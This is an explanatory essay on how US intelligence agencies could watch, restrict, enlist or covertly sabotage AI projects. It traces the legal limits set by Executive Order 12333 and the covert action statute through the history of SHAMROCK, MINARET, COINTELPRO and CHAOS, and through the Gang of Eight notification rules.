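# Intelligence agencies and AI projects: past practice, legal limits and the risk of covert government action

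## What intelligence agencies do and how they could affect an AI project

Intelligence agencies gather information about other countries for their governments, guard against foreign spies and, when political leaders order it, act abroad in secret. They have long been interested in science and technology, and that interest now extends to AI projects, meaning organised efforts by companies or states to build the most capable AI systems. Many of these projects belong to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A common goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though definitions vary.

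Governments have reason to pay attention to AI projects because an advanced AI system could change warfare and espionage, and because its weights could be stolen. Weights are the numbers that training produces. They are stored as files, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, told The Washington Times (2025) that AGI could be "a true game changer" if it emerged. He also conceded that American agencies had not watched technological and economic targets well enough, and said that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, wanted the agency to return to aggressive operations and stealing secrets.

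### The American agencies

The United States divides its intelligence work among 18 organisations, known together as the intelligence community. Four offices matter most to an AI developer. Statutes set out part of their duties, and *Executive Order 12333*, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981 and George W. Bush revised in 2008, sets out much of the rest.

| Office | Main work | Answers to | Where it mainly works |
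|---|---|---|---|
| Director of National Intelligence (DNI) | Heads the intelligence community, sets its priorities, oversees its budget | The president | Washington |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Recruits human sources, analyses information, carries out covert action | The president, through the DNI | Abroad |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Intercepts communications and other signals, protects classified government networks | The secretary of defense, and the DNI on intelligence matters | Against foreign targets, partly from inside the United States |
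| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Investigates crime, catches foreign spies | The attorney general | At home |

The director of national intelligence (DNI) has less authority than the title suggests. The DNI cannot override the legal responsibilities of department heads or the CIA's director, and a department head who thinks an instruction exceeds the DNI's authority can raise the dispute with the National Security Council or the president. The DNI's own office may collect information only openly or from public sources.

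Its influence on AI policy grew in October 2026, when Donald Trump chose the current director, Jay Clayton, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The force will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities and on the federal role. The arrangement is public and is not evidence of secret operations, but it means that one official both heads the intelligence community and leads the government's dealings with AI developers.

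The FBI works mainly inside the United States and the CIA mainly abroad. The FBI's director coordinates human spying inside the country, and the CIA's director coordinates it everywhere else. Under the order, the CIA may not do internal security work in the United States, and it may not eavesdrop there electronically except for training, testing or countering hostile surveillance. With small exceptions, only the FBI may search property in the country for intelligence purposes without the owner's consent. An American intelligence officer visiting a laboratory in San Francisco is therefore most likely from the FBI, perhaps with a warning about foreign spies or a question about an employee. The FBI also has a seat on an AI task force that the Justice Department announced in November 2026. The task force aims, among other things, to protect against misuse of AI by foreign states, according to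 National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

The division between foreign and domestic work is less clear for the NSA, because foreigners' messages often pass through American cables and companies. No other agency may intercept signals unless the secretary of defense delegates the work. The NSA also oversees the security of classified government systems, so its staff have a defensive reason to study powerful AI models. It has worked directly with frontier developers since June 2026. Its British counterpart is GCHQ.

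### Four terms and one training run

Suppose the US government learns that a rival state has begun a large training run, the long computation on many thousands of chips that produces a new model.

Intelligence collection means gathering information without trying to change anything. An agency might study satellite pictures of an AI project's data centre, read its engineers' published papers, intercept their messages or recruit one of them. Some of this work is done openly and some in secret.

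Counterintelligence officers worry instead that the rival has agents inside American companies and that its training run may even build on stolen weights. They try to find those agents, warn the companies and stop further losses. The United States Code's *§3003. Definitions* (2023) defines counterintelligence as information and activities meant to "protect against" spying and sabotage by foreigners. The definition in the President's order also includes deceiving, exploiting and disrupting hostile spies. Counterintelligence can therefore be quite aggressive, for instance by letting a spy steal a doctored file, but its proper object is the foreign spying and not the rival's AI programme as such.

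If the United States secretly tries to make a rival's training run fail, that is covert action, which American law defines as government activity to influence conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. The rival can see that the run failed but cannot show who caused it. The president must authorize a covert action with a finding, a written determination that the operation serves national security.

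A clandestine operation conceals the activity itself, as when a recruited engineer copies the training plans without anyone noticing. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, Michael DeVine's 2022 guide for Congress, distinguishes this from covert action, which conceals the sponsor. His examples of covert action include the CIA's part in the 1953 coup in Iran, where the coup itself was public. His clandestine examples include recruiting a foreign source and surveilling a facility in hostile territory. Such operations need no finding, though Congress may still have a right to be notified of them. "Clandestine" describes how an operation is carried out, so an operation to collect intelligence can also be clandestine.

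These words have legal meanings that ordinary readers may miss. The Intercept (2014) published a passage from a Defense Intelligence Agency handbook warning staff that "one can be led astray by relying on the generic or commonly understood definitions". The same caution applies to official denials. For example, if a spokesman denies any covert action against a foreign AI company, the agency could still be reading the company's email.

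### Watching, restricting, enlisting, sabotaging

An intelligence agency can watch an AI project by reading its staff's messages, recruiting an employee, photographing its buildings or following its publications and job advertisements. Much of this needs no secrecy, and governments can also ask for information outright. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that members of Trump's AI task force met on 3 December 2026 with six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year. The companies choose and pay those auditors, so officials learn much less than they would from their own inspector.

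American officials have complained that they do too little secret surveillance in China. Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in July 2025 that penetration of Chinese technology companies was "still quite low", according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. He also said that the agencies were caught off guard when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that January. Both statements are more than a year old, and any improvement since then would probably be classified.

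A government can restrict a project by limiting what it may build, buy, publish or sell. It might ban chip exports to the project, require a licence before release, or impose secrecy on its research. Intelligence agencies seldom hold such powers themselves. More often they assess the threat, and another department or the president acts on it. The government has to disclose a formal restriction at least to its target, since a company cannot obey a rule it doesn't know about, but it may forbid the company to tell anyone else. Informal pressure leaves less trace. For example, an official might telephone an executive and suggest that a release would be unwise. Officials have more reason to work this way where their formal powers are limited, and by October 2026 Congress had passed no law broadly regulating AI, according to KUNR.

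Enlisting a project means putting its products or people to work for the state. Much of this happens in public. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI for experiments with AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. The month before, Anthropic had announced Claude Gov, a version of its model for national security work. The company adjusted Claude Gov to accept documents with classified markings, which the public version might refuse to handle. Hindustan Times described the frontier developers' models as widely used in every American intelligence agency.

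An intelligence agency can also enlist a company secretly, even without the company's knowledge. Under the President's order, an agency may buy goods and services from a private American firm without revealing that it is the customer. A small firm that labels data or sells computing time could in principle serve an agency for years without knowing it. Universities have a little more protection, because an agency needs the consent of appropriate university officials before making a contract. Governments can also compel help through legal orders that the recipient is forbidden to discuss.

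Sabotage means making the project fail or making its product worse. It could involve damaging a data centre, supplying faulty components, corrupting training data or altering the finished model without its owners noticing. (The word is narrower in American surveillance law, where *50 U.S. Code § 1801* ties it to specific federal crimes.) Outside war, a government has little use for open sabotage, because acknowledging the damage would mean announcing an attack. Sabotage is therefore the activity on this list most likely to require secrecy throughout, and the one for which outsiders should expect the poorest evidence.

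In practice the categories overlap. An agency that has a source on the staff or access to the network in order to spy already has much of what it would need for sabotage. A company that discovers the intruder may be unable to tell whether the aim was spying or sabotage.

### Whose project it is, and where

What American law permits intelligence agencies to do to a target depends mostly on whether the target is a US person and whether it is in the United States. A US person is, broadly, an American citizen, a permanent resident or a company incorporated in the country, unless a foreign government directs and controls the company. US persons keep this status abroad, so an American engineer still has it at a conference in Singapore. Foreigners in the United States also have some protection, because the agencies must use the least intrusive technique feasible for any collection inside the country.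 A Chinese researcher on a work visa in California is better protected in this respect than a colleague in Beijing.

Of the three kinds of target, a private American developer is the hardest for American agencies to reach lawfully. Before an agency uses a technique for which the police would need a warrant, the attorney general must find probable cause that it is aimed at a foreign power or its agent. The CIA and the NSA may not gather foreign intelligence inside the country for the purpose of learning about Americans' domestic activities, a limit imposed in response to abuses exposed in the 1970s. Agencies also may not secretly place someone in an American organisation to influence what it does. The President's order makes exceptions for lawful FBI investigations and for organisations that consist mainly of people who are not US persons and that reasonably appear to act for a foreign power.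 Planting an officer at OpenAI to steer its research would appear to break this rule.

But the protection has gaps. If foreign spies are inside a developer, a lawful counterintelligence investigation may gather a lot of information about its employees and networks, and frontier developers are the kind of company foreign spies would target. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. To challenge a breach of the order, a developer would first have to discover it, and then rely on a statute or the Constitution.

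United States law treats foreign companies very differently. The United States Code defines foreign intelligence to include information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of any foreign organisation, whether or not it has links to a foreign government. The research plans of DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral therefore both qualify. The US government may well spare Mistral because of its friendly relations with France, but that would be a policy choice, not a legal requirement. The Code's surveillance statute sets a stricter test for information about an American company, which must be necessary to protecting the country. Information about foreigners need only relate to protecting it. These rules don't bind the country where the spying happens, and its courts may treat the same operation as a serious crime.

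American agencies may collect intelligence on a foreign state's AI programme at least as freely as on a foreign company. But damaging a state's own facility raises questions of sovereignty and the use of force under international law, and the state can retaliate in kind. The line between company and state is not always clear. A private Chinese developer may take state money or work for the army, and an agency planning to damage its data centre would have to judge whether Beijing would see this as an attack on a business or on China.

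### What counts as evidence

Official documents are the most reliable guide to what agencies are allowed to do, and declassified files sometimes show what they did. A rule that permits a practice doesn't prove that agencies have used it. For example, the rule on contracts with a hidden customer doesn't show that any agency has signed one with an AI developer. Court records can add sworn testimony and documents that one side tried to withhold, although in national security cases the public often sees only part of the file.

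Reporting from unnamed sources is weaker evidence because readers cannot check it. A British source told Hindustan Times that everyone in the country's intelligence community had access to a language model cleared for top-secret material. The claim is plausible but rests on one person's word. Officials who speak under their own names, as Ellis and Warner did, risk their reputations if they mislead, but they also have causes to promote. Ellis was describing his own agency's plans, and Warner wanted the agencies to do more. Any claim about what an agency is doing now to an AI project is conjecture, however well informed, if it is inferred from what the agency could do or once did elsewhere.

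As of late 2026, no official document, court record or press investigation was known to have established that a government had run a covert operation against one of its own AI developers. This lack of evidence means less than it would in most subjects, since a successful clandestine operation would leave no public evidence. Any claim that such an operation has taken place is still conjecture.

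## The domestic spying programmes exposed in the 1970s

Many of the limits on what American intelligence agencies may do at home go back to a Senate investigation in 1975 and 1976. In December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in The New York Times that the CIA had been spying on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. A month later the Senate set up a select committee under Senator Frank Church of Idaho to examine the CIA, the NSA, the FBI and the Internal Revenue Service. The Church Committee published its final reports in April 1976. Of the programmes it uncovered, SHAMROCK bears most directly on AI companies. Under SHAMROCK, private firms gave the government their customers' messages for 30 years without a court order.

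### SHAMROCK: how the telegraph companies came to cooperate

During the Second World War, telegraph companies had to show all international messages to military censors, who passed copies of useful foreign ones to military intelligence. This was due to stop when the war ended, but the Army's signals intelligence branch, whose work the NSA later took over, wanted part of it to continue. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* uses Army letters to reconstruct how the branch achieved this.

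On 18 August 1945 the Army sent two representatives to New York to ask for copies of all foreign governments' telegrams entering, leaving or crossing the United States. An official at ITT refused outright. A vice-president of Western Union agreed to provide them unless the attorney general ruled the practice illegal. The representatives went back to ITT on 21 August and suggested to a vice-president that his company wouldn't want to be the only one to refuse. ITT's president agreed that day, on the same condition as Western Union. RCA's president was also willing but wanted to hear from the attorney general first.

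The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part. Army and Navy lawyers had given favourable opinions, but the executives doubted that these would hold up in a civil court. They also worried that the telegraph workers' union would find out and report them. They wanted the attorney general, Tom Clark, to promise them protection, but the committee found no document showing that he made that promise in 1945. ITT and Western Union had begun taking part anyway by 1 September, and RCA by 9 October.

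The executives remained nervous. In 1947 they asked for assurances from President Truman, Clark and the secretary of defense, James Forrestal. Forrestal met representatives of ITT and RCA that December. He said he spoke for Truman and told them that their help was essential and that they would not face federal prosecution, but he warned that he could not bind his successors.

Forrestal then tried to make the arrangement lawful. Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 barred telegraph staff from disclosing the messages they handled, and in June 1948 his office asked Congress to relax the section so that chosen agencies could obtain foreign governments' messages. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the change in private, though not unanimously. Forrestal's representative did not want the full Senate to debate it, and the bill went no further. Forrestal's successor, Louis Johnson,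 renewed the assurances in 1949, and there is no sign that the companies ever asked for them again.

The companies had therefore received promises from officials who might soon leave office, but no court order and no change in the law. The committee's NSA report was cautious about whether section 605 covered telegrams copied purely for foreign intelligence, but the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* listed section 605 among the statutes that the agencies had violated.

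### Why it lasted thirty years

SHAMROCK survived largely because so few people thought about it. Middle managers at the companies inherited the arrangement and assumed that someone had checked it. No company could find a written agreement, and all said they had helped out of patriotism and without payment. Nobody asked whether the NSA was reading Americans' telegrams. One manager at the NSA looked after the programme from 1952 to 1970. According to Snider's *Recollections of the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA*, Louis Tordella, the agency's deputy director for most of that time, told the committee's investigator that he sometimes heard nothing about the programme for years. As far as Tordella knew, no president after Truman had been aware of it.

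One company noticed the copying in 1968, when a vice-president of Western Union International found the NSA's microfilm machine in the transmission room. When staff asked the NSA's courier about it, he said he was from the Department of Defense and did not know the basis for the arrangement. The NSA went on receiving the company's messages to one foreign country until 1972, when officials discovered the copying again and stopped it.

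New technology let the NSA learn far more from the messages the companies provided. In the 1950s its staff sorted paper tapes and microfilm largely by hand, and there were too many messages to select by content. RCA began to store its traffic on magnetic tape in 1963, and by the following year the NSA could search it electronically, including for the names of particular Americans. In 1966 the CIA rented an office in Manhattan under the guise of a television tape company, so that the NSA could copy the tapes nearby. In the programme's last two or three years, analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. The executives had agreed in 1945 to help with foreign governments' messages and apparently never learned that the NSA had gone further. An AI company that gave an agency access to user data for one purpose might likewise never learn that the agency was using it for another, because the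 agency might not need to make a new request.

The programme came to light through a CIA file known as the "family jewels", compiled after the agency's director ordered staff in 1973 to report past abuses. It mentioned an office in New York for copying telegrams. The committee received the file in May 1975. That month James Schlesinger, by then secretary of defense, ended SHAMROCK. The NSA said the programme was no longer producing much of value and that the risk of exposure had grown.

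President Ford telephoned senators to ask them not to publish the report. The committee voted to publish it anyway, and on 6 November Church read it aloud, naming the companies. Snider, who wrote the report, had recommended leaving out their names because he feared that exposure would discourage other firms from helping. The companies soon faced lawsuits and a hostile hearing in the House.

### MINARET: the watch list

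The NSA searched for names from a watch list. From the early 1960s, according to the Church Committee, other agencies asked the NSA to check the messages it intercepted for particular people, mainly travellers to Cuba and people who might threaten the president. The FBI also wanted to know which American firms did business with Cuba. The list expanded in October 1967, when the Army asked for evidence that foreign governments were influencing American peace and "Black Power" groups. The NSA then selected international messages to, from or mentioning the people on the list. It codenamed the work MINARET in 1969.

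Between 1967 and 1973, about 1,200 American names appeared on the civil disturbance list, and the FBI supplied about 950 of them. The NSA sent other agencies about 2,000 reports between 1969 and 1973, and had destroyed its earlier reports. It estimated that a tenth of the reports came from messages between two Americans. The targets included radical groups, celebrities and ordinary protesters. Listing an organisation could expose the messages of all its members.

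The committee found no significant foreign support for the protesters or control over them. The NSA's director, Lew Allen, testified that the watch lists had helped prevent a major terrorist act, but a senior FBI official said his bureau had received very little of value.

The NSA took unusual care to hide its part in MINARET. Staff left the agency's name and the usual serial number off the reports, and asked some recipients to destroy the material or return it within two weeks. The agency's general counsel argued that no statute limited its interception work, and that the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, did not apply to Americans' international messages intercepted for foreign intelligence.

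That position became harder to defend in 1972, when the Supreme Court ruled in the *Keith* case that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, even for national security. Clarence Kelley, the FBI's director, argued that the NSA's work was different because its staff did not know whose messages they would pick up, although the FBI had supplied most of the names. In October 1973 the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, told the NSA that the watch list was legally questionable, and the agency stopped accepting Americans' names. Prosecutors dropped a criminal case that year to avoid describing the programme in court. The public learned the details when Allen testified to the committee in October 1975.

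The NSA usually removed American names, including those of firms, before it circulated a report. The Church Committee asked whether officials should learn a company's name if an intercepted message showed an American executive negotiating to sell a foreign government large quantities of a crucial material. The same question would arise if the NSA overheard a foreign ministry discussing a purchase from an American AI developer.

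### COINTELPRO and CHAOS

With COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", the FBI moved from watching people to disrupting their work. The programme first targeted the Communist Party, in 1956. According to Wikipedia's *COINTELPRO*, the FBI added the Socialist Workers Party in 1961, the Ku Klux Klan in 1964, Black nationalist groups in 1967 and the New Left in 1968. Over 15 years the FBI approved more than 2,000 actions.

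Agents used what they learned through surveillance to harm the people they targeted. They might learn from an informant or an intercepted letter where a person worked, whom he distrusted and whether his marriage was in trouble. They would then write anonymously to his employer to get him fired, or to his wife to break up the marriage. They also tried to stop people from speaking, teaching and publishing. An agency might do something similar to an AI company, without touching its computers, by sending an anonymous letter that falsely accuses a leading researcher of selling secrets. The researcher could then lose access to the company's systems for months while managers investigated.

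The FBI justified the programme as a way to protect national security and prevent violence. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) found that it was also meant to maintain the existing social and political order, a purpose the bureau was less ready to admit. The report called the programme's name a misnomer for "domestic covert action", since most of the targets were Americans and not foreign spies. It traced the programme partly to frustration with Supreme Court rulings that limited what the government could do openly against dissidents. Officials who wanted to slow down an AI company but had no legal power to do so could be similarly tempted to act covertly.

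COINTELPRO remained secret until March 1971, when activists burgled an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent stolen files to newspapers. The FBI ended the programme the next month.

CHAOS, the main subject of Hersh's article, was the CIA's attempt to find foreign influence on American protest. Between 1967 and 1974 the agency opened files on about 7,200 Americans and indexed some 300,000 names, taking much of its material from FBI reports. It justified this as foreign intelligence but defined a foreign connection very loosely. The Church Committee recorded that a CIA request to the NSA covered Americans in radical politics who had lived or travelled abroad or attended international conferences. Almost every senior AI researcher in the United States would have a foreign connection by that standard.

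These programmes were more than the wrongdoing of a few rogue officers. At least two attorneys general and two defense secretaries knew in general terms that the NSA was monitoring Americans' international messages, and none of them stopped it. The Church Committee observed that most of the activities it examined took place during foreign or domestic crises, when the public and all branches of government broadly supported their aims.

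### The rules that followed

The National Security Act of 1947, which created the CIA, denies the agency law enforcement powers and internal security functions. The CIA ran CHAOS in spite of this rule, but the rule did end its part in another operation. In late 1972 the agency helped the NSA monitor telephone calls between the United States and South America for drug deals. Early in 1973 the CIA's general counsel, Lawrence Houston, concluded that this was law enforcement, and the CIA withdrew. No such statute restricted the NSA, which continued the monitoring until June. The act still allows the CIA to gather foreign intelligence, and to do some of that work inside the United States.

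After the investigations, Congress created permanent intelligence committees and in 1978 required court approval for much national security surveillance at home. Presidents wrote many of the other rules, most importantly in Executive Order 12333. Under that order, an agency may collect, keep or share information about US persons only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. The permitted categories are broad and include anything public, anything collected with the person's consent, foreign intelligence (including about companies), and evidence of possible crimes that an agency comes across by chance.

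Agencies must use the least intrusive technique feasible, a requirement that also protects US persons abroad. It affects how agencies collect information more than whether they may. For example, if an agency can learn what it needs about an AI company's computing capacity from planning documents and electricity contracts, it shouldn't intercept the engineers' email. If those sources aren't enough, it may use a more intrusive technique that the procedures allow.

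The order also restricts secret participation in American organisations. Normally, anyone participating on behalf of an intelligence agency must disclose that link to appropriate officials of the organisation. An agency may waive this requirement if it follows approved procedures and its head, or someone the head designates, decides that secrecy is essential to a lawful purpose. The ban on using such a person to influence the organisation is much stricter. An agency may not ask someone else to do what the order forbids, or conduct covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion, policies or media.

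The president can amend the executive order without a vote in Congress, as George W. Bush did in 2003, 2004 and 2008. The attorney general approves the detailed procedures. New procedures go to the congressional intelligence committees but do not need their consent. However, only Congress can remove the CIA's statutory bar, and an executive order cannot authorise an agency to break a statute.

### An informant inside an AI company

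Suppose an intelligence agency wants an engineer at an American AI company to report secretly on how close the company is to AGI. The agency has no reason to suspect foreign involvement.

The CIA and the NSA would have great difficulty justifying this. An American company's training run in Texas is not foreign intelligence as the President's order defines it, and the ban on looking into Americans' domestic activities is another obstacle. They might argue that the engineer has consented, but consent has to come from "the person concerned", which here is more naturally the company. Paying a consultant to recruit the engineer would not help, because the agencies may not ask others to do what the order forbids.

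The FBI has wider powers at home, but it too would need a lawful purpose, such as investigating a crime. Curiosity about the company's progress would probably not be enough. The simplest lawful course is to ask the company. If its chief executive agreed, the engineer could report without colleagues knowing, since the order requires disclosure only to appropriate officials.

Suppose the FBI has good reason to think that a foreign intelligence service has recruited someone in the company. The FBI may then open a counterintelligence investigation, and secrecy becomes much easier to justify because a warning to management might reach the spy. The engineer could report who has access to the model weights, who copies unusual files and which results a foreign government would most like to steal. To identify those results, the engineer would have to explain how far the company has got. The FBI may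 keep what it learns during a lawful investigation and may pass it to other agencies so that they can decide whether it is relevant to their work. The CIA could therefore lawfully receive much of what it could not have sent the engineer to find.

Some protections, such as the probable cause test for intercepting the engineers' messages, would still apply during the investigation. But the FBI could give its informant a more active role, because the ban on influencing an organisation has an exception for lawful FBI investigations. The informant might persuade a manager to move a suspect to another team, which could also slow the company's work.

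A great deal therefore depends on how much evidence of foreign penetration the FBI needs, which the order leaves to procedures that the attorney general approves. MINARET and CHAOS both began with a suspicion of foreign influence on American groups. Frontier developers are obvious targets for foreign spies, so a similar suspicion about them would be easier to support and harder to disprove.

### Did the reforms work?

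Writing 23 years after the investigation, Snider said that the NSA had adopted strict rules and was especially careful with Americans' communications. Companies still worked with the agencies, but lawyers took part and the agreements were in writing. The Daily Signal's *What Guides the US Intelligence Community* (2016) similarly emphasised the strict approvals that agencies need before they collect information on a US person. Snider knew the subject unusually well, but by then he was the CIA's inspector general and was writing in the CIA's journal. He also wrote before the attacks of September 2001.

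After the September 11 attacks, President Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some of Americans' international communications without court orders, and telephone companies helped. The New York Times revealed this in December 2005. In 2008 Congress shielded the companies from lawsuits and passed Section 702, which lets the government compel American companies to help it collect foreigners' communications. Critics therefore argue that the reforms gave such surveillance new legal forms. Common Dreams' *New Documents Shed Light on One of the NSA's Most Powerful Tools* (2014) criticised Congress for leaving Executive Order 12333 alone even after Edward Snowden's leaks, although the order was the only constraint on American surveillance of foreigners abroad.

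The critics' account fits the history of surveillance better than Snider's does. Forrestal failed to get Congress to legalise the companies' help in 1948, but 60 years later Congress passed a law that went considerably further. Snider's account is better on disruption, since no programme on the scale of COINTELPRO has come to light since 1971. But COINTELPRO ran for 15 years before burglars found the files, so the absence of a known successor is only moderate evidence that none exists.

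## The US covert action law applied to AI projects

The investigations of the 1970s also changed the law on secret US operations abroad. When Dwight Eisenhower had the CIA overthrow Iran's government in 1953, no statute required him to tell Congress. Today, a president who wants the CIA to sabotage a foreign AI project must first approve a finding and normally report it to members of both houses before the operation starts. The law covers only efforts to influence conditions abroad, so it hardly applies to a secret attempt to slow an American developer, though that does not make such an attempt lawful.

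### How Congress came to regulate covert action

In December 1974, after revelations about secret operations in Southeast Asia, Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan amendment. It barred the CIA from spending money on a covert action unless the president found the operation important to national security and described it to the appropriate committees "in a timely fashion". Six committees qualified, according to *Covert Action* (Cumming, 2006), a legislative history written for Congress. In 1980 Congress cut the number to two, the new intelligence committees of the Senate and the House.

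That year Congress also let presidents limit advance notice to eight congressional leaders, now nicknamed the Gang of Eight, an option presidents still have. Jimmy Carter had not told the committees in advance about his failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that a president who feared leaks could tell a smaller group, so that at least somebody in Congress would know.

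The Iran-Contra affair showed how easily officials could avoid these rules. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to help the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, although Congress had restricted military aid to them. The administration told Congress about neither the sales nor the funding. According to Cumming's chronology, the CIA's director, William Casey, agreed in 1986 to warn the Senate committee before an ongoing operation first supplied significant military equipment, but several months earlier Reagan had already signed a finding that authorised secret missile transfers to Iran.

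Reagan responded to the scandal in 1987 with a directive that required written findings and banned retroactive ones, but a president can revoke a directive without asking Congress. Congress passed a bill in 1990, but George H. W. Bush vetoed it. He objected, among other things, to a statement that Congress expected to hear "within a few days" about any operation that began without notice. Under the bill, a US request that a foreign government or private citizen carry out a covert action would itself have counted as a covert action. Congress removed that provision, and Bush signed the revised bill in 1991.

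The dropped provision could matter for AI. If an American official asked an allied intelligence service to damage a Chinese data centre, and the ally agreed to do it with its own people and money, the request alone would have required a presidential finding under the 1990 bill. Under the 1991 act, lawyers could argue over whether the ally was acting on America's behalf or for its own reasons.

### What counts as covert action

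The 1991 act is now section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which covers national security. *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, as the section is titled, defines a covert action as a government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, where the government intends that its role will not be "apparent or acknowledged publicly". Because the definition depends on intent, an operation remains a covert action even after a newspaper exposes it.

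The definition does not depend on which agency acts or whom it targets. Sabotaging a private Chinese developer could influence economic conditions, and sabotaging an army laboratory could influence military ones. The conditions must be abroad, but the activity can take place in the United States, so an officer in Virginia who corrupts a data set on its way to Shanghai could be carrying out a covert action.

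Congress excluded several kinds of activity from the definition, including those whose "primary purpose" is to acquire intelligence. An agency can therefore break into a foreign laboratory's network and copy its research plans without a finding, but it would need one before using the same access to ruin a training run. If it wanted to do both, its lawyers would have to decide which purpose was primary, and section 3093 gives no test for that.

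"Traditional" counterintelligence is also exempt. This would probably cover letting a foreign spy steal doctored model weights, but not attacking the rival's whole data centre because it was running stolen weights. Similar exceptions cover traditional diplomacy, traditional military activities and traditional law enforcement by American agencies, along with routine support for any of them. The section does not define "traditional", and there is no established practice of sabotaging AI training to use as a comparison.

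The members of Congress who negotiated the final text in 1991 said that the definition was meant to clarify existing understandings, not relax them, and that it did not cover efforts to mislead a potential adversary about American military capabilities. The Pentagon could therefore plausibly argue that it needed no finding to plant false reports that a military AI system worked far better than it did, perhaps leading a rival's engineers to pursue a useless approach.

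### What the president must decide and put in writing

Before authorising a covert action, the president must determine that it is necessary to support "identifiable foreign policy objectives" and important to national security. Keeping a hostile state from building AGI first would probably qualify, while helping an American company take customers from a French one would be harder to justify. But section 3093 gives judges no role in approving the president's finding and sets no penalty for ignoring the rules.

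The finding must be in writing. If the United States must act immediately and there is no time to prepare one, someone must record the president's decision when he makes it and turn the record into a written finding within 48 hours. Apart from this emergency rule, a finding may not approve anything that has already happened. If the CIA learned one evening that a rival would move a newly trained model to a secure site by morning, the president could approve an operation by telephone, but the agency could not act first and ask him two days later.

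The finding must list every government agency that will pay for the operation or take a significant part in it. It must also state whether the government expects to use an outside party in a significant way. It need not name that party, and the requirement does not cover the government's own contractors. Several frontier AI developers already have Pentagon contracts. If one of them helped with a covert action, officials might call it a contractor and leave it out of the finding. It is unclear from this section of the law whether a contract for unrelated work would be enough to justify that.

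A finding cannot authorise action that violates the Constitution or any federal statute. It can authorise action that breaks foreign law, as most covert action does. Section 3093 does not mention international law. According to DeVine, Caroline Krass told senators as the nominee for CIA general counsel that the United States complied with international law in covert action "to the extent possible".

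The section also bans covert action intended to influence American political processes, public opinion, policies or media. Executive Order 12333 contains the same ban, but because the ban is also in statute, a president could not lift it by amending the order.

Congress backed these rules with limits on spending. Under section 3094 of the U.S. Code, no agency may spend money on a covert action until there is a finding. The rule covers money from any source, including the proceeds of an arms sale, which officials used in Iran-Contra. Agencies also may not use their funds for an intelligence activity that Congress has refused to fund. U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) restates that a secret budget line does not make an unlawful operation lawful.

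### Whom the president must tell

Normally the president must report a finding in writing to both intelligence committees as soon as possible after approving it and before the operation begins. Agencies must then keep the committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant failures, and must hand over information the committees request, including the legal basis for the operation. The need to protect sensitive sources and methods limits both duties somewhat. The president must also report significant changes to an operation, such as an expansion that puts lives at risk or could seriously damage relations with another country.

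In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may limit the report to the Gang of Eight, which consists of the leaders of both parties in each house and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. He must give them written reasons for the limit and give the other committee members a general description of the finding. Within 180 days he must either let every committee member see the finding or give the eight a new statement of reasons. Each new statement starts another 180 days, and he can issue as many as he likes.

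The president may act without telling anyone in Congress beforehand, but must then inform the full committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. Congress and the first President Bush disagreed over what "timely" meant, and the statute still sets no deadline for this notice. An operation against a training run that lasts a few weeks could easily be over before the committees heard of it.

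None of these members can veto the operation. Senator Howard Baker had a provision added in 1980 to make that clear, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*.

### Is telling eight people a real check?

The executive branch argues that telling so few people protects secrecy. If an American agent inside a Chinese laboratory is about to corrupt a training run, a leak could get the agent killed. The negotiators of the 1991 act accepted limited notice for operations of "extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life", though they expected the executive branch to be just as strict about which of its own people knew.

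Supporters add that the eight can take their objections directly to the president and, over time, influence funding. The CIA usually pays for a new operation from a contingency reserve and asks Congress to refill it each year, so the leaders could press their colleagues to refuse. Snider, the former CIA inspector general, argued that an administration would have to "think twice" if the committees opposed an operation, because it would want their support if the operation failed or became public. In a passage that DeVine quotes, he added that any operation lasting more than a year would need the committees' help with funding.

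Critics think the eight know too little to use this power. Representative Jane Harman complained in 2006 that they could not "take notes, seek the advice of their counsel", or discuss what they heard with colleagues on the committees. *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), noted that the ban on talking to colleagues seemed to be a convention rather than a binding rule. If so, congressional leaders have accepted tighter limits than the law imposes. The sponsors of the 1980 law had expected the committees to write procedures under which the eight would decide when the full committees should hear of an operation. The Congressional Research Service found no such procedures in the committees' rules, and congressional participants told it that any procedures in use had come from the executive branch.

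Critics also say that presidents have used limited notice too often. Dennis Blair, later director of national intelligence, told senators that neither the CIA's detention programme nor the NSA's surveillance after September 11 had been covert action, so limiting notice to the Gang of Eight had been wrong in both cases. FAS pointed out that his account of the detention programme appeared to conflict with that of Michael Hayden, a former CIA director. If officials this senior can disagree about whether a programme was covert action, ordinary members of Congress are unlikely to know which rules applied to it.

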